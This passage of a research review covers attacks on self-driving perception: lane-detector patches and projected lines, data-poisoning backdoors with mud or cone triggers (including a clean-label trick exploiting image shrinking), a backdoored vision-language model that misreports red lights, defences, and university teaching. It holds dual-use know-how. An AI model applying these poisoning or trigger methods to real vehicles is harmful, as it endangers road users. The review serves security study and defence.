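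End-to-end lateral deviation takes a lot of computation, because each image has to be generated from where the previous one steered the car. Sato and Chen also designed a shortcut that is fast enough to use while training a model. It runs the lane detector on one image, lets the simulated car follow the true lane centre for the next few steps, and records how far the car strays. Under attack, this had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.97 with the full measure.

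*Safety2Drive* (2025), a collection of dangerous scenarios for testing driving systems, still reports a lane detector's accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks rather than how far the car would stray from its lane.

### Projected lines and shadows

Light can create a false lane line without any physical mark on the road. Sato and Chen describe an experiment by Nassi and colleagues in which a drone projected lane lines onto a road at night and misled a Tesla Model S. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also mentions that digital billboards can display false lanes, and lists shadows cast by the sun among the patterns that can mislead a lane detector.

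A projection leaves nothing on the road afterwards, but Jing and colleagues note that it works only in the dark and that a driver can easily see it. An attack that uses shadows needs sunshine, and the shadows move during the day.

### Which systems have researchers tested again?

The original results come from old software. The Tesla in the sticker experiment ran a 2018 version, and the newest version of OpenPilot that Sato and colleagues attacked dates from December 2019. Sato and Chen later tested the dirty patch on four research models connected to OpenPilot's controller, but not on newer lane detectors from OpenPilot or Tesla.

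*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites the 2020 patch as its example of an attack that makes a car leave its lane, and calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. Carmakers have changed their networks since then, so the OpenPilot success rates and the Tesla's swerve can't show how a car on sale today would respond to the same marks.

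## Can a lane detector be sabotaged during training?

An attacker can sabotage a lane detector during training by altering a small share of the training images, a method called data poisoning. Researchers have trained detectors this way that score normally on ordinary test images but shift or lose the lane lines when a traffic cone or a patch of mud appears on the road. The hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the object that activates it is the trigger. Data poisoning creates a weakness in the network, whereas an attacker who designs a dirty patch or a painted line has to find one in a finished network.

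*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that carmakers often pay outside companies to label their images, so a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reports no known case of poisoning outside research.

### How a network learns a hidden rule

The TuSimple dataset has 3,626 training images. Suppose an attacker adds mud to 363 of them, about 10%, and moves the lane labels in those images 60 pixels to one side. Training then lowers this average:

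average loss = (loss on 3,263 clean images with correct lines + loss on 363 muddy images with shifted lines) / 3,626

The network gets the lowest average loss by finding the real lines in clean images and shifting them in muddy ones, because doing the same thing on every image would give a high loss on one of the two sets. If the developer's test images contain no mud, the network's accuracy looks normal. With the earlier example camera, a 60-pixel shift is 0.9 m of road at a distance of 15 m, enough to take a car to the edge of a highway lane.

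### Wrong labels and clean labels

The attack above uses wrong labels, which anyone can spot by comparing the labelled lines with the paint in the images. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because the labels look correct. Han and colleagues did this by exploiting the step in which software shrinks each photograph before the network processes it.

PolyLaneNet, for example, takes images of 320 × 180 pixels, so a 1280 × 720 photograph has 16 pixels for each one that remains. If the shrinking function uses only four of the 16, an attacker can control the small image by changing those four and leaving the other 12 alone. The attacker starts with photograph A, which shows a right-hand bend, and a small image B, which shows a left-hand bend with the trigger added. Software then looks for an altered photograph A′ that resembles A at full size and B after shrinking:

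minimise ‖A′ − A‖ + ‖shrink(A′) − B‖

A person who checks A′ sees a right-hand bend with a matching label and no trigger. The network receives the shrunken image, which shows a left-hand bend with the trigger but is still labelled as a right-hand bend. The attacker has to know which shrinking function the developer uses, but only a few are common, so they can prepare some images for each. A developer could detect the attack by looking at the shrunken images, but Han and colleagues expect most checks to cover only the originals.

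### From traffic cones to mud

Han and colleagues built the first physical backdoor for lane detection. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BadLANE, whose trigger keeps working as the viewpoint and weather change. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DBALD, which was designed to make the trigger harder to notice in the training images.

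| Study | Trigger | Training images poisoned | Result on image files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two traffic cones, one upright and one on its side | 0.6–2.8% | Detected lane turned by 19–26° on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scattered mud-brown pixels | 10% | 83–95% success |
| Liao and colleagues | Realistic mud | 10% | 81–95% success on TuSimple, 67–76% on CULane |

The ranges cover four lane detectors in each study. The results for Han and colleagues come from their wrong-label attack.

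Han and colleagues placed their cones in the neighbouring lane, close to the line. The backdoor is meant to respond only to this arrangement, so ordinary roadworks should rarely set it off. In networks without a backdoor, the same cones turned the detected lane by about 3° at most. Twenty poisoned images were almost as effective as 100. The clean-label version turned the detected lane by 21° to 35°.

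The paper's introduction also gives a success rate of about 96%, but none of its experiments reports that figure. An appendix describes the success rates as very low when calculated from lane points. Han and colleagues attribute the low rates to the calculation, which counts every line in the image although the attack bends only the car's own lane. In a road test, a small unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit roadside trees. Han and colleagues don't report how many runs they made.

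When Zhang and colleagues moved a fixed arrangement of cones to an unexpected place, the attack's success rate on LaneATT fell from 94% to 55%. They therefore scattered 900 brown pixels at random within a small square to imitate mud, and put the square in a different place in each image. The network learned to react to the colour and amount of mud instead of its shape, and moving the mud reduced success only to 87%. To make the attack work in rain, snow, sunlight and shadow, they trained a second network to generate triggers that already included the effects of these conditions.

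The success rate is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. This measure makes weak attacks look more effective than they are. A plain white square used as a trigger on PolyLaneNet scored about 53% in every condition, including the one it was trained for, and several other failed attacks scored about the same. A score of 53% therefore probably means the attack had no effect. When the goal was to straighten the lines, every method scored at least 86%, presumably because most highway lines are already nearly straight.

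A test with a robot car gives clearer evidence because it measured how often the car left its lane. A backdoored LaneATT steered the car at 1 km/h along a straight indoor model road. The car left its lane in 5–10% of runs on a clean road, 90–95% with a mud sticker on the road, and 75–85% with dirt on the lens. Each figure comes from 20 runs. But mud is common, so the attacker can't control when such a backdoor activates, and a test drive on a dirty road might reveal it.

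### Hiding the trigger, and testing it on real roads

The brown pixels that Zhang and colleagues added in their BadLANE attack look pasted on. For DBALD, Liao and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint mud or a cone into each photograph, with two loss terms to keep the lane lines and the surroundings unchanged. A program that detects AI-generated images flagged 59% of the BadLANE images made from the CULane dataset, but less than 3% of the DBALD ones.

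They also used gradients to find where on the road changes affect the loss most, and placed the trigger there. This raised the success rate on CULane by 3 to 7 percentage points over random placement. To do this, the attacker needs a network with the same architecture as the victim's, whereas Han and colleagues' poisoned images worked without the attacker knowing the victim's architecture.

Poisoning 1% of the images instead of 10% weakened the attack only moderately. Its success rate at shifting the lines on CULane fell from 74% to 64% for LaneATT and from 77% to 68% for RESA, a segmentation model.

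For a physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed real cones on four closed roads by day and night. The attack on LaneATT succeeded on 57% of 100 of these images. When they used software to alter the images, success fell to 45% with rain, 48% with blur and 49% with partial occlusion. The simulated rain removed about a fifth of the successes, although they call all three drops slight. In a separate test on 50 photographs of mud, the success rate was 62%.

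These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. No car was steered by the network's output, and Liao and colleagues give no result for the same roads without cones. They don't say whether 57% is a share of images or of lane points. If it refers to lane points, it is barely above the 53% that failed attacks scored in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although those used different images.

### Checking the data

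The most direct defence is to keep poisoned images out of the training set. A developer can use cryptographic signatures to check that nobody has changed a dataset on its way from the supplier. But as *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out, even a trusted supplier may have received poisoned data. Datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain many wrong labels, so a few suspicious labels don't prove an attack.

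Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both images and text, to look for anything unusual in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of the cone images and 3% of the mud images. This check looked for odd objects, but DBALD's more obvious flaw is in its labels, which still misplace or omit the lane lines. A developer could compare each label with the visible paint, or with the output of a network trained on trusted data, but none of the three studies tried this. This comparison would not catch clean-label poisoning unless the developer also checked the shrunken images.

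### Repairing the network

A developer who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the network, which means training it further on clean images. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that this worked well on image classifiers, even with little clean data. It worked less well on lane detectors. After 50 passes through clean data, BadLANE's success rate on LaneATT had fallen by only 7 percentage points, and DBALD's from 74% to 64%. Each lane-detector study tried fine-tuning on only one model, and researchers presenting an attack have little reason to search for the settings that would best defeat it.

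Pruning removes neurons from the network. The idea draws on *BadNets* (2017), an early study in which a small sticker made a network misread traffic signs. Some neurons in that network responded specifically to the sticker. Since such neurons do little on clean images, *Fine-Pruning* (2018) proposed removing the neurons least active on those images and then fine-tuning the rest.

In lane detectors, the backdoor and the normal function seem harder to separate:

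| Attack and model | Neurons removed | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadLANE, LaneATT | 0 of 512 | 95% | 94% |
| BadLANE, LaneATT | 75 of 512 | 90% | 92% |
| BadLANE, LaneATT | 125 of 512 | 30% | 62% |
| DBALD, LaneATT | 0 of 512 | 74% | 74% |
| DBALD, LaneATT | 400 of 512 | 21% | 16% |

Han and colleagues found the same with SCNN. As they pruned the model, its accuracy on images with cones stayed near 70% at first and then fell. If pruning had removed the backdoor, accuracy would have risen towards the 94% that the model scored on clean images.

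Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist perturbations, addresses a different threat.

### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger from the finished network. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a method for classifiers, searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the network probably has a backdoor. Han and colleagues could not apply this to lane detectors because lane positions are continuous numbers rather than a list of classes.

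*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) adapts the search to continuous outputs. It looks for a small change to the input that makes the network give nearly the same answer for very different images. In simplified form, it minimises

(1/d) · Σ variance of output j across all test images

where d is the number of outputs and the sum runs over all of them. This should suit a backdoor that makes all the lanes disappear, because the output is then always empty. It seems less suited to one that shifts the lines by 60 pixels, since the shifted lines still follow each road. Liao and colleagues did not test it.

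ODSCAN is a method that searches for backdoors in object detectors, including those for traffic lights. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) identified only two backdoor defences designed for object detectors, and both focused on finding backdoors rather than removing them.

### Has anyone done this to a traffic-light model?

Nobody appears to have shown an equivalent attack on an ordinary traffic-light detector using a physical trigger and a real camera, though two digital studies come close.

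Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, poisoned a traffic-light classifier in a driving simulator without tampering with its images or labels. They assumed that a company retrains its classifier when its cars move to a new town, and that the attacker controls electronic billboards beside some of the lights. During retraining, the billboards showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. The classifier learned to rely partly on the animals instead of the lamps. After retraining, the attacker swapped the pictures.

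The classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 77% with billboards at 3 of the town's 37 lights, and to 34% with billboards at all of them, which is about what guessing among three colours would give. Patel and colleagues don't report how often the classifier mistook red for green. In the test swap they describe, a red light appeared with the fish, which the classifier had learned to associate with yellow.

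In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into a model that describes images in words. When a 50 speed-limit sign was in the picture, the model described red lights as green in all 50 test images, but it never made this mistake without the sign. The attackers controlled the whole training process, so they had more power than a dishonest data supplier would. A similar backdoor that replaced the word "dog" with "cat" still worked 87% of the time after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images.

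## Does a fooled model mean a fooled car?

A detector can misread many camera images without changing how the car drives, because the car does not act on each image separately. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested five attacks that hide stop signs from a detector, and none made a simulated car run the sign. But shadows and road marks that lower a lane detector's accuracy by only a few percentage points stopped a small test car from finishing most of its runs. The outcome depends largely on when the errors occur and how long they last.

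### What happens after a misreading

In a modular system, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive images that seem to show the same object. The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found the object in several images in a row, and deletes the track only after several misses in a row. Wang and colleagues list four detections and six misses for Apollo, three and five for Autoware, and four and 40 for a tracker from a research paper.

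Suppose an attack hides a sign in 60% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive images is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the attack works on 90% of images, the chance is 53%. If a tracker drops a sign only after 40 consecutive misses, even an attack that works on 98% of images has only a 45% chance of succeeding over a given 40 images. But once the tracker has dropped the sign, requiring repeated detections helps the attacker, because the detector has to find the sign several times in a row before the car reacts to it again.

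Failing to detect a sign affects the planner's decision only when the car is close enough to need to brake but still has room to stop. The controller then limits how quickly the steering can change, and at Level 2 a driver may still have time to take over.

Hiding a red light would not send Apollo through a junction, because Apollo stops when it can't find a light that is on its map. The attacker needs a false green that lasts for several images, as in the ATLAS road test.

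### Stop signs that the detector missed

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with patterns from earlier attacks and stood them at the roadside. They filmed each sign as an approaching car would see it, from 45 m down to 4 m away. They ran four detectors on the videos and recorded how often each missed the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The rest of the simulated car consisted of a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

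Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of images, depending on the attack and the detector. The car still stopped in time in all ten runs at each of 40, 48 and 56 km/h (25, 30 and 35 mph). The attacks worked best on distant signs. As the car approached, the detector found the sign again before the car had to brake.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It comes from YOLOv2, which could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. The same calculation gives a miss rate of about 66% for the unaltered sign, so most of the attack's apparent success was YOLOv2's normal failure to detect distant signs.

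Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind. They made two changes:

- **Size of the sign.** Earlier attackers trained their patterns on small and large signs equally often. But a car at constant speed takes the same number of images in every metre of road, and the sign looks small for most of the way. The number of images that show it at a width of s pixels is proportional to 1/s², so the new patterns were trained mostly on small signs.
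- **Distance.** They trained the patterns only for the stretch of road between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the last point where the car can still stop.

The table shows how often the detector missed the sign and how often the car then ran it. The original attacks caused no violations in these cases.

| Detector | Missed signs, original attack | Missed signs, redesigned attack | Violations at 40 km/h | Violations at 48 km/h | Violations at 56 km/h |
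|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds the researchers left out because the car did not reliably stop even without an attack. They had to add a smoothness term to the loss to get the 10% for YOLOv5.

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign less often than the original attack on YOLOv2, yet at 56 km/h it made the car run the sign every time, so an average miss rate is a poor measure of the danger. The attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

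Braking strength matters for the same reason. The main tests seem to assume hard braking at about 6 m/s², which stops a car from 56 km/h in about 20 m. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 m. With this gentler braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. So the claim that earlier attacks have no effect on the car holds only for the main tests' settings. However, YOLOv5 detected an unaltered sign in only 25% of images at 35 to 40 m, so the car might have run the sign in some of these runs even without an attack.

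Earlier attacks on pedestrian detection were more successful. A printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average, and in 82% after the redesign. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so it is hard to say how much of the 47% the pattern caused.

The simulation may also understate the attacks. The software deleted detections at random, but real misses probably come in clusters, for example while sunlight hits the sign at a certain angle. Clustered misses are more likely to make a tracker drop the sign. Nobody drove a real car past the printed signs with the complete system running. The attackers also had full access to the detectors.

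### When small errors add up

A car makes one decision at a stop sign, but lane centring is a continuous loop. Each steering command changes the next image, so the loop can correct an error or amplify it.

Suppose a false mark shifts the detected centre of the lane by 0.2 m, wherever the car is. The controller follows it and settles 0.2 m off centre. This is harmless in most lanes, and the car steers back once it has passed the mark. Now suppose the network also gets worse as the car moves off centre, because it has seen few images from there, and that this adds half of the car's current deviation to the error. The car then settles where its deviation x satisfies

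x = 0.2 + 0.5x

which gives 0.4 m. If the network adds 80% of the deviation instead of half, the result is 1 m, enough to take a car 1.8 m wide over the line of a 3.6 m lane. At 100% or more, the car never settles. The designers of the dirty road patch exploited this loop by predicting where each error would take the car.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tested such a loop on real hardware, using a small wheeled robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s. A network took the lower half of each camera image as input and predicted a point on the road to steer towards. The researchers ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. They measured steering deviation, the difference between the steering value under attack and the average value in trials without an attack.

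| What the researchers changed | Average steering deviation | Change in images processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | – |
| Steering command overwritten | 0.723 | about 0 |
| PGD on the camera image | 0.419 | −69% |
| Camera image replaced with a synthetic road | 0.342 | −1% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | +4% |
| FGSM on the camera image | 0.272 | −21% |
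| Random noise on the camera image | 0.196 | −1% |
| Some images dropped | 0.083 | −75% |
| Images delayed | 0.067 | −75% |

PGD slowed the robot's software because the robot's own processor had to compute the perturbation. The slowdown probably explains little of the steering error, since delays of similar size had much less effect on their own.

The table is a poor guide to the relative strength of FGSM and PGD. Both could change each pixel value by up to about 57 on the scale of 0 to 255, seven times the limit in the LaneNet attack. But the PGD attack started from a random point and took only ten steps, which together covered a tenth of the allowed distance, so most of its perturbation was random noise.

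All the attacks except the projected lines assume that the attacker has already broken into the robot's software. Someone with that access can simply overwrite the steering command. Doing so had the largest average effect, although the results varied widely between trials. The projected lines are more relevant to an outsider because they needed no access, and they disturbed the steering as much as FGSM did.

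The study did not measure the robot's actual path, so it can't show how often the robot left its lane. The robot also had one camera and no tracker, so it lacked much of the protection that kept the car safe in the stop-sign simulations.

### Shadows, tyre marks and glare

Lane detectors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set of 14 ordinary sights that can mislead a lane detector. They fall into four groups: road damage (including repairs and tyre marks), traffic that hides the lines, shadows, and reflections. The researchers created 94 scenes in a driving simulator, most of them both with and without the disturbance.

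On average, these sights lowered the accuracy of five lane detectors by 5.4 percentage points and their F1 score by 10.7. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, by 7.4 points, perhaps because the shadow of a fence or a power line can look much like a lane line. At the highest of five severity levels, accuracy fell by an average of 19 points.

Losses were larger on real photographs. On 1,400 images from highways and city streets, LaneATT lost 13.6 points with shadows and 7.5 with road damage. The researchers chose images that clearly showed each problem, so these figures do not represent an average drive.

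They also ran eight of the scenes with complete driving systems in the simulator. OpenPilot drifted more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds in 92% of the images from the road-damage scenes, and in one scene tyre marks led it into a wall. The main results include no matching figure for undamaged roads, which is a serious gap because cars in Sato and Chen's tests strayed about 0.2 m in one second without any attack. Apollo stopped in six of eight tests, which would block traffic but is less likely than drifting to cause a head-on crash.

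The successor to this benchmark, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does include a comparison. LMDrive, a driving model that processes language as well as camera images, exceeded the same 0.285 m limit in 77.5% of cases with the misleading sights and 11.25% without them.

They also rebuilt four routes on a model road and drove two small vehicles along them, ten times per route in each condition. A run counted as a success if the vehicle finished without a collision.

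| Vehicle | Model | Finished without misleading sights | Finished with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBot | LaneATT | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| LIMO | Dolphins, a vision-language model | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The scores on still images barely reflected this. Dolphins scored 63.1 out of 100 on questions about driving scenes with the misleading sights, and 64.5 without them. An average over many images hides the few that matter, and one bad stretch of road is enough to make a vehicle crash. The scores therefore understated the danger to the car, whereas the detector's score in the stop-sign tests exaggerated it.

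Full-size cars would probably cope better than the JetBot and the LIMO. The JetBot made only two steering decisions a second and could choose only left, right or straight ahead. The LIMO failed in 17 of 40 runs even on clean routes.

Still, the results suggest that a lane detector's weaknesses matter even if nobody exploits them. An attacker can choose the place and refine the pattern, but shadows and worn roads are likely to be far more common than attackers.

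Zhang and colleagues chose their categories partly from official crash databases in the United States and Britain, which record shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors. Most vehicles in such databases have human drivers, so the entries show that these conditions are dangerous but don't show that they have fooled driving software. Researchers staged the attacks on the Tesla, OpenPilot and ATLAS themselves, so the success rates don't measure how often anyone would try this on a public road. A real attack might also be hard to recognise, because an investigator could mistake a painted line that misleads a car for a bad road repair.

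### Cars that draw their own map

Newer systems often replace the separate lane detector with online map construction. A network combines images from cameras all around the car and draws a bird's-eye map of road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, which the planner uses. A patch designed to bend a lane line in one front camera's image may not work on such a network, although these networks have their own weaknesses.

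*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the networks that map the road as a car drives tend to draw it as symmetrical. Of 100 scenes where only one side of the road turned off or split, MapTR drew a symmetrical road in about a third and VectorMapNet in 60, without any attack. The researchers think one reason is that only about a fifth of the scenes in the dataset are asymmetrical. The networks also use one road edge as a clue to the other.

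An attacker can strengthen this tendency by hiding the point where the road edge begins to turn. The researchers did this with either a bright torch or a printed patch at the roadside. They chose the torch's position by querying the network (a black-box attack) and designed the patch's pattern with PGD (a white-box attack). One goal was to make a turning disappear from the map. The other was to make the road edge appear to turn too early, so that the planner would steer the car into the real edge.

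They tested both on MapTR and a standard route planner:

| Condition | Scenes with an unreachable destination | Scenes with a planned path across the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 10% |
| Torch, random search for a position | 34% | 22% |
| Torch, chosen position | 44% | 27% |
| Patch, random search for a position | 33% | 11% |
| Patch, chosen position | 44% | 21% |

The two columns come from separate attacks, one for each goal. The torch raised the share of unsafe paths by up to 17 percentage points. Placing it by random search was enough to produce 12 of those points, so much of the danger comes from glare itself. The patch depended more on careful placement.

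The usual map score, mean average precision, again reflected little of the effect. When the torch made road edges appear to turn too early, MapTR's score fell only from 47.1% to 44.4%, while the share of scenes with unsafe paths almost tripled.

The researchers repeated the attacks outdoors with a test car at eight places. The torch made the turning disappear from the map at all eight and the patch did so at seven, compared with one without an attack. Making the road edge turn early was harder, and worked at three places with the torch and two with the patch. In two night-time scenes, only the torch attack that hid the turning worked, presumably because the patch was barely visible to the camera in the dark.

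In these tests the network drew a false map, but the car never used that map to drive. The researchers judged each map and planned path from a single moment. A car redraws its map many times a second, and the interference fades as the car passes the torch, so it might correct the error in time. A missed turning would often mean only a detour, but a false road edge leaves less time for correction.

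The attack also affected VAD, an end-to-end model that plans a path from camera images in a single network. The average distance between its planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 m to 3.71 m. This distance includes errors along the road as well as to the side, so the car would not necessarily have strayed a full lane. Still, combining the modules into one network did not remove the weakness. VAD builds a map internally, and errors in that map can spread to the path. Deng and colleagues had already shown that steering-angle networks are easy to fool when the attacker has full access to the network and much harder to fool otherwise.

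Neither goal involved traffic lights, so the study can't show whether a poster could make an end-to-end model run a red light. Such a model has no separate colour label to change, so the attacker would have to alter the planned path, which also depends on other traffic and the car's speed.

A closed-loop test would show whether these errors last long enough to cause a crash. *Safety2Drive* provides 70 simulated test items for this purpose, based on standards and regulations, and lets testers add digital, physical and backdoor attacks to them.

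The tendency to draw symmetrical roads is at least partly fixable. When the researchers trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetrical scenes, the share of unreachable destinations under attack fell by up to 11 percentage points, but the share of unsafe paths fell by no more than 3.

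## What are students asked to attack and defend?

University courses on these attacks usually have students carry one out, but cover the defences only in lectures. Road examples most often use a stop sign. Traffic lights and lane lines appear mainly in final-year projects and theses, where students can spend months on one system. There is no common syllabus, and the courses below are only examples.

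### Stop signs, a model car and a Tesla

In the University of Colorado Denver's course CSCI 5773, Li teaches FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack in one session of about two and a half hours, using a stickered stop sign as the driving example. The homework covers attacks but not defences. Students program FGSM and PGD and run them on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They then test whether the altered images also fool networks of other designs, experiment with expectation over transformation, and write a report. Correct code counts for 40% of the mark, experimental method 30%, analysis 20%, and code quality 10%.

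Li's sample code contains a mistake that shows why students should test a model before attacking it. A comment describes the network as a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, but the code loads a version trained on ImageNet, a different dataset with 1,000 classes. The two datasets number their classes differently, so this network would misclassify almost every CIFAR-10 picture even without an attack. The demonstration starts with ε = 0, which means no perturbation, so a student who checked the first result would see the mistake.

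*TA for SP22 CSE 569S* (2022), a teaching assistant's description of a course at Washington University in St. Louis, says that students trained adversarial patches so that YOLO would not recognise a stop sign or a human body. They tested the patches on a small car in a model city. The description doesn't mention a defence.

Xiao's *Automotive & Adversarial Learning*, a lecture for the course CS 253 at ShanghaiTech University, again uses a traffic sign as its example. It presents posters and stickers that make a classifier identify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Xiao also explains how researchers test these patterns. They photograph the sign from fixed positions, then film it from a car that approaches from about 75 m away at up to 32 km/h, and run a sample of the video frames through the classifier. This tests the patterns at many distances, but the classifier's output doesn't control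 the car.

The other half of Xiao's lecture covers false satellite positions. Tang and colleagues used one to make Apollo look at the wrong traffic light, but Xiao's example targets a human driver who follows a navigation app. The attacker chooses a false position where the mapped roads resemble the real ones, so the app's instructions still seem plausible. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 people followed the false directions. The lecture includes no exercise on traffic lights or lane lines.

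Zhejiang University's course on the security of connected devices covers traffic lights. Its lecturer, Xiaoyu Ji, helped develop the laser attack by Yan and colleagues. In *Internet of Things Security*, Ji presents that attack alongside others that project patterns onto signs or use sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. But the discussion question on adversarial examples for self-driving cars is how to make a stop sign register as a speed limit. Ji also uses a stop sign as the example of a physical backdoor.

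Zhejiang University's security laboratory, USSLAB (2026), asks each student in another security course to replicate the research paper they presented in class and write a report of up to three pages. Topics include self-driving cars and adversarial examples, so a student could choose an attack on traffic lights or a defence.

KAIST, a South Korean university, uses case studies in its course *EE515 Security of Emerging Systems*. In October 2024 a student, Hyunmin Ju, presented Jing and colleagues' sticker attack on a Tesla. The defences Ju listed were better lane detection, combining several sensors, and stronger protection against copying the model. Classmates asked how a less sensitive lane detector could stay accurate, and whether Tesla had made its cars less secure by removing radar. The session was a discussion, not a lab, but Kim (2024) also asks students to form groups and propose their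 own projects.

The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), Rutgers University and Temple University are developing teaching modules with a $127,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation. According to NJIT, the labs will cover image recognition, object detection and voice assistants. Students could apply what they learn to self-driving cars, among other areas. Cong Shi, who leads the work at NJIT, says most AI courses teach students to build and test models on clean data and don't cover attacks.

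A stop sign is a convenient first target because it always means the same thing, a student can print one, and a single wrong label counts as success. Traffic lights are harder because they change colour, and lane lines are harder because an attack has to affect the steering over many images. But students who have only worked with signs may not learn that a car can still stop when its detector misses the sign in most images.

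### Which defences do the courses name?

The lectures name a wide range of defences:

| Defence | Courses that name it |
|---|---|
| Train the model on attacked images | Colorado Denver, Zhejiang, ShanghaiTech |
| Filter or randomly change the image before the model processes it | Colorado Denver, Zhejiang, ShanghaiTech |
| Detect altered images and reject them | Colorado Denver, Zhejiang, ShanghaiTech |
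| Rebuild a clean version of the image with a generator | Zhejiang, ShanghaiTech |
| Combine several models | Colorado Denver, ShanghaiTech |
| Prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer | Colorado Denver |
| Compare the camera with other sensors | Colorado Denver, KAIST |
| Compare successive images | Colorado Denver |
| Compare the satellite position with what the camera shows | ShanghaiTech |
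| Remove suspicious training data | Zhejiang |

The amount of detail on defences varies. Xiao fits the defences against adversarial examples onto one slide, divided into those that detect an attack and those that prevent one. Ji gives the formula for adversarial training, which adds the loss on attacked images to the loss on clean ones. Ji also explains how to disrupt a perturbation, either by resizing the image by a random amount and placing it at a random position on a larger background, or by using a generator to redraw it.

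Ji points out that defences against poisoned data can lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking, and that an attacker who knows the defence can design around it. The slides on adversarial examples list neither drawback, although both apply there too, so a student could easily mistake the defences for finished solutions.

None of these courses requires students to build a defence and try to break it. A student could choose to do so in a project at KAIST or Zhejiang, and Shi expects students to try out defences in the new NJIT labs.

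### Student projects on Apollo's traffic lights

Several students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore have attacked the traffic-light recognition in Baidu's Apollo for their final-year projects. The university lists nine undergraduates who did projects with Rui Tan's research group between 2020 and 2022, and Tan supervised others later.

The projects' results conflict. In Ying Ting Goh's *Adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle*, the model withstood FGSM. In Milla Samuel's *FGSM attacks on traffic light recognition of the apollo autonomous driving system*, almost invisible perturbations made the model fail in bright and rainy scenes. Beh (2021), in *Universal adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle*, found that a universal perturbation made the model fail in conditions other than daylight. Cheong (2023), in *Adversarial example construction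 against autonomous vehicle (part 2)*, found that FGSM worked at ε values of 0.15 to 0.25, and that the time of day, rain and fog generally made no difference.

The size of ε may explain part of the conflict. If Cheong used the usual scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value changed by 38 to 64 levels out of 255. Xu and colleagues allowed only 8 in their attack on LaneNet. Changes as large as Cheong's are easy to see and might work in any weather. Samuel's were much smaller and may have needed a scene that the model already found difficult. The students may also have used different images or versions of Apollo. Their abstracts give no success rates, so the projects are hard to compare more closely.

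Cheong also found Apollo's existing safeguards generally ineffective, and Samuel's attack got past all of them. One safeguard compares the detected colour with recent frames. An attacker who can edit the camera stream could alter every frame in the same way, so the detected colour would be consistently wrong. This would be harder with a poster or laser, because its effect changes as the car moves.

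Beh suggested remedies but did not test them. The research group has published several defences, including one that uses a changing set of networks. The undergraduates mostly worked on attacks, both in these projects and in the courses.

Few student projects deal with lane lines. One at Nanyang is Tay's *Laser beam attacks on lane detection models* (2023). Another is Clash's poster *Spoofing AI Image Processing Techniques for Lane Detection*, from Morgan State University in the United States. Clash found that water and shiny road surfaces made a conventional, edge-based lane detector draw lines in the wrong places, and proposed using only the red colour channel, removing noise and reducing reflections. Clash reports that these steps have little effect on normal lane detection, but gives no success rates. The steps also target water and shiny surfaces, which, unlike an attacker, can't adapt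 to a defence.

Even longer student projects may target traffic signs. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gao attacked models that detect and classify traffic signs, using gradients estimated from queries.

### A lane attack in a driving simulator

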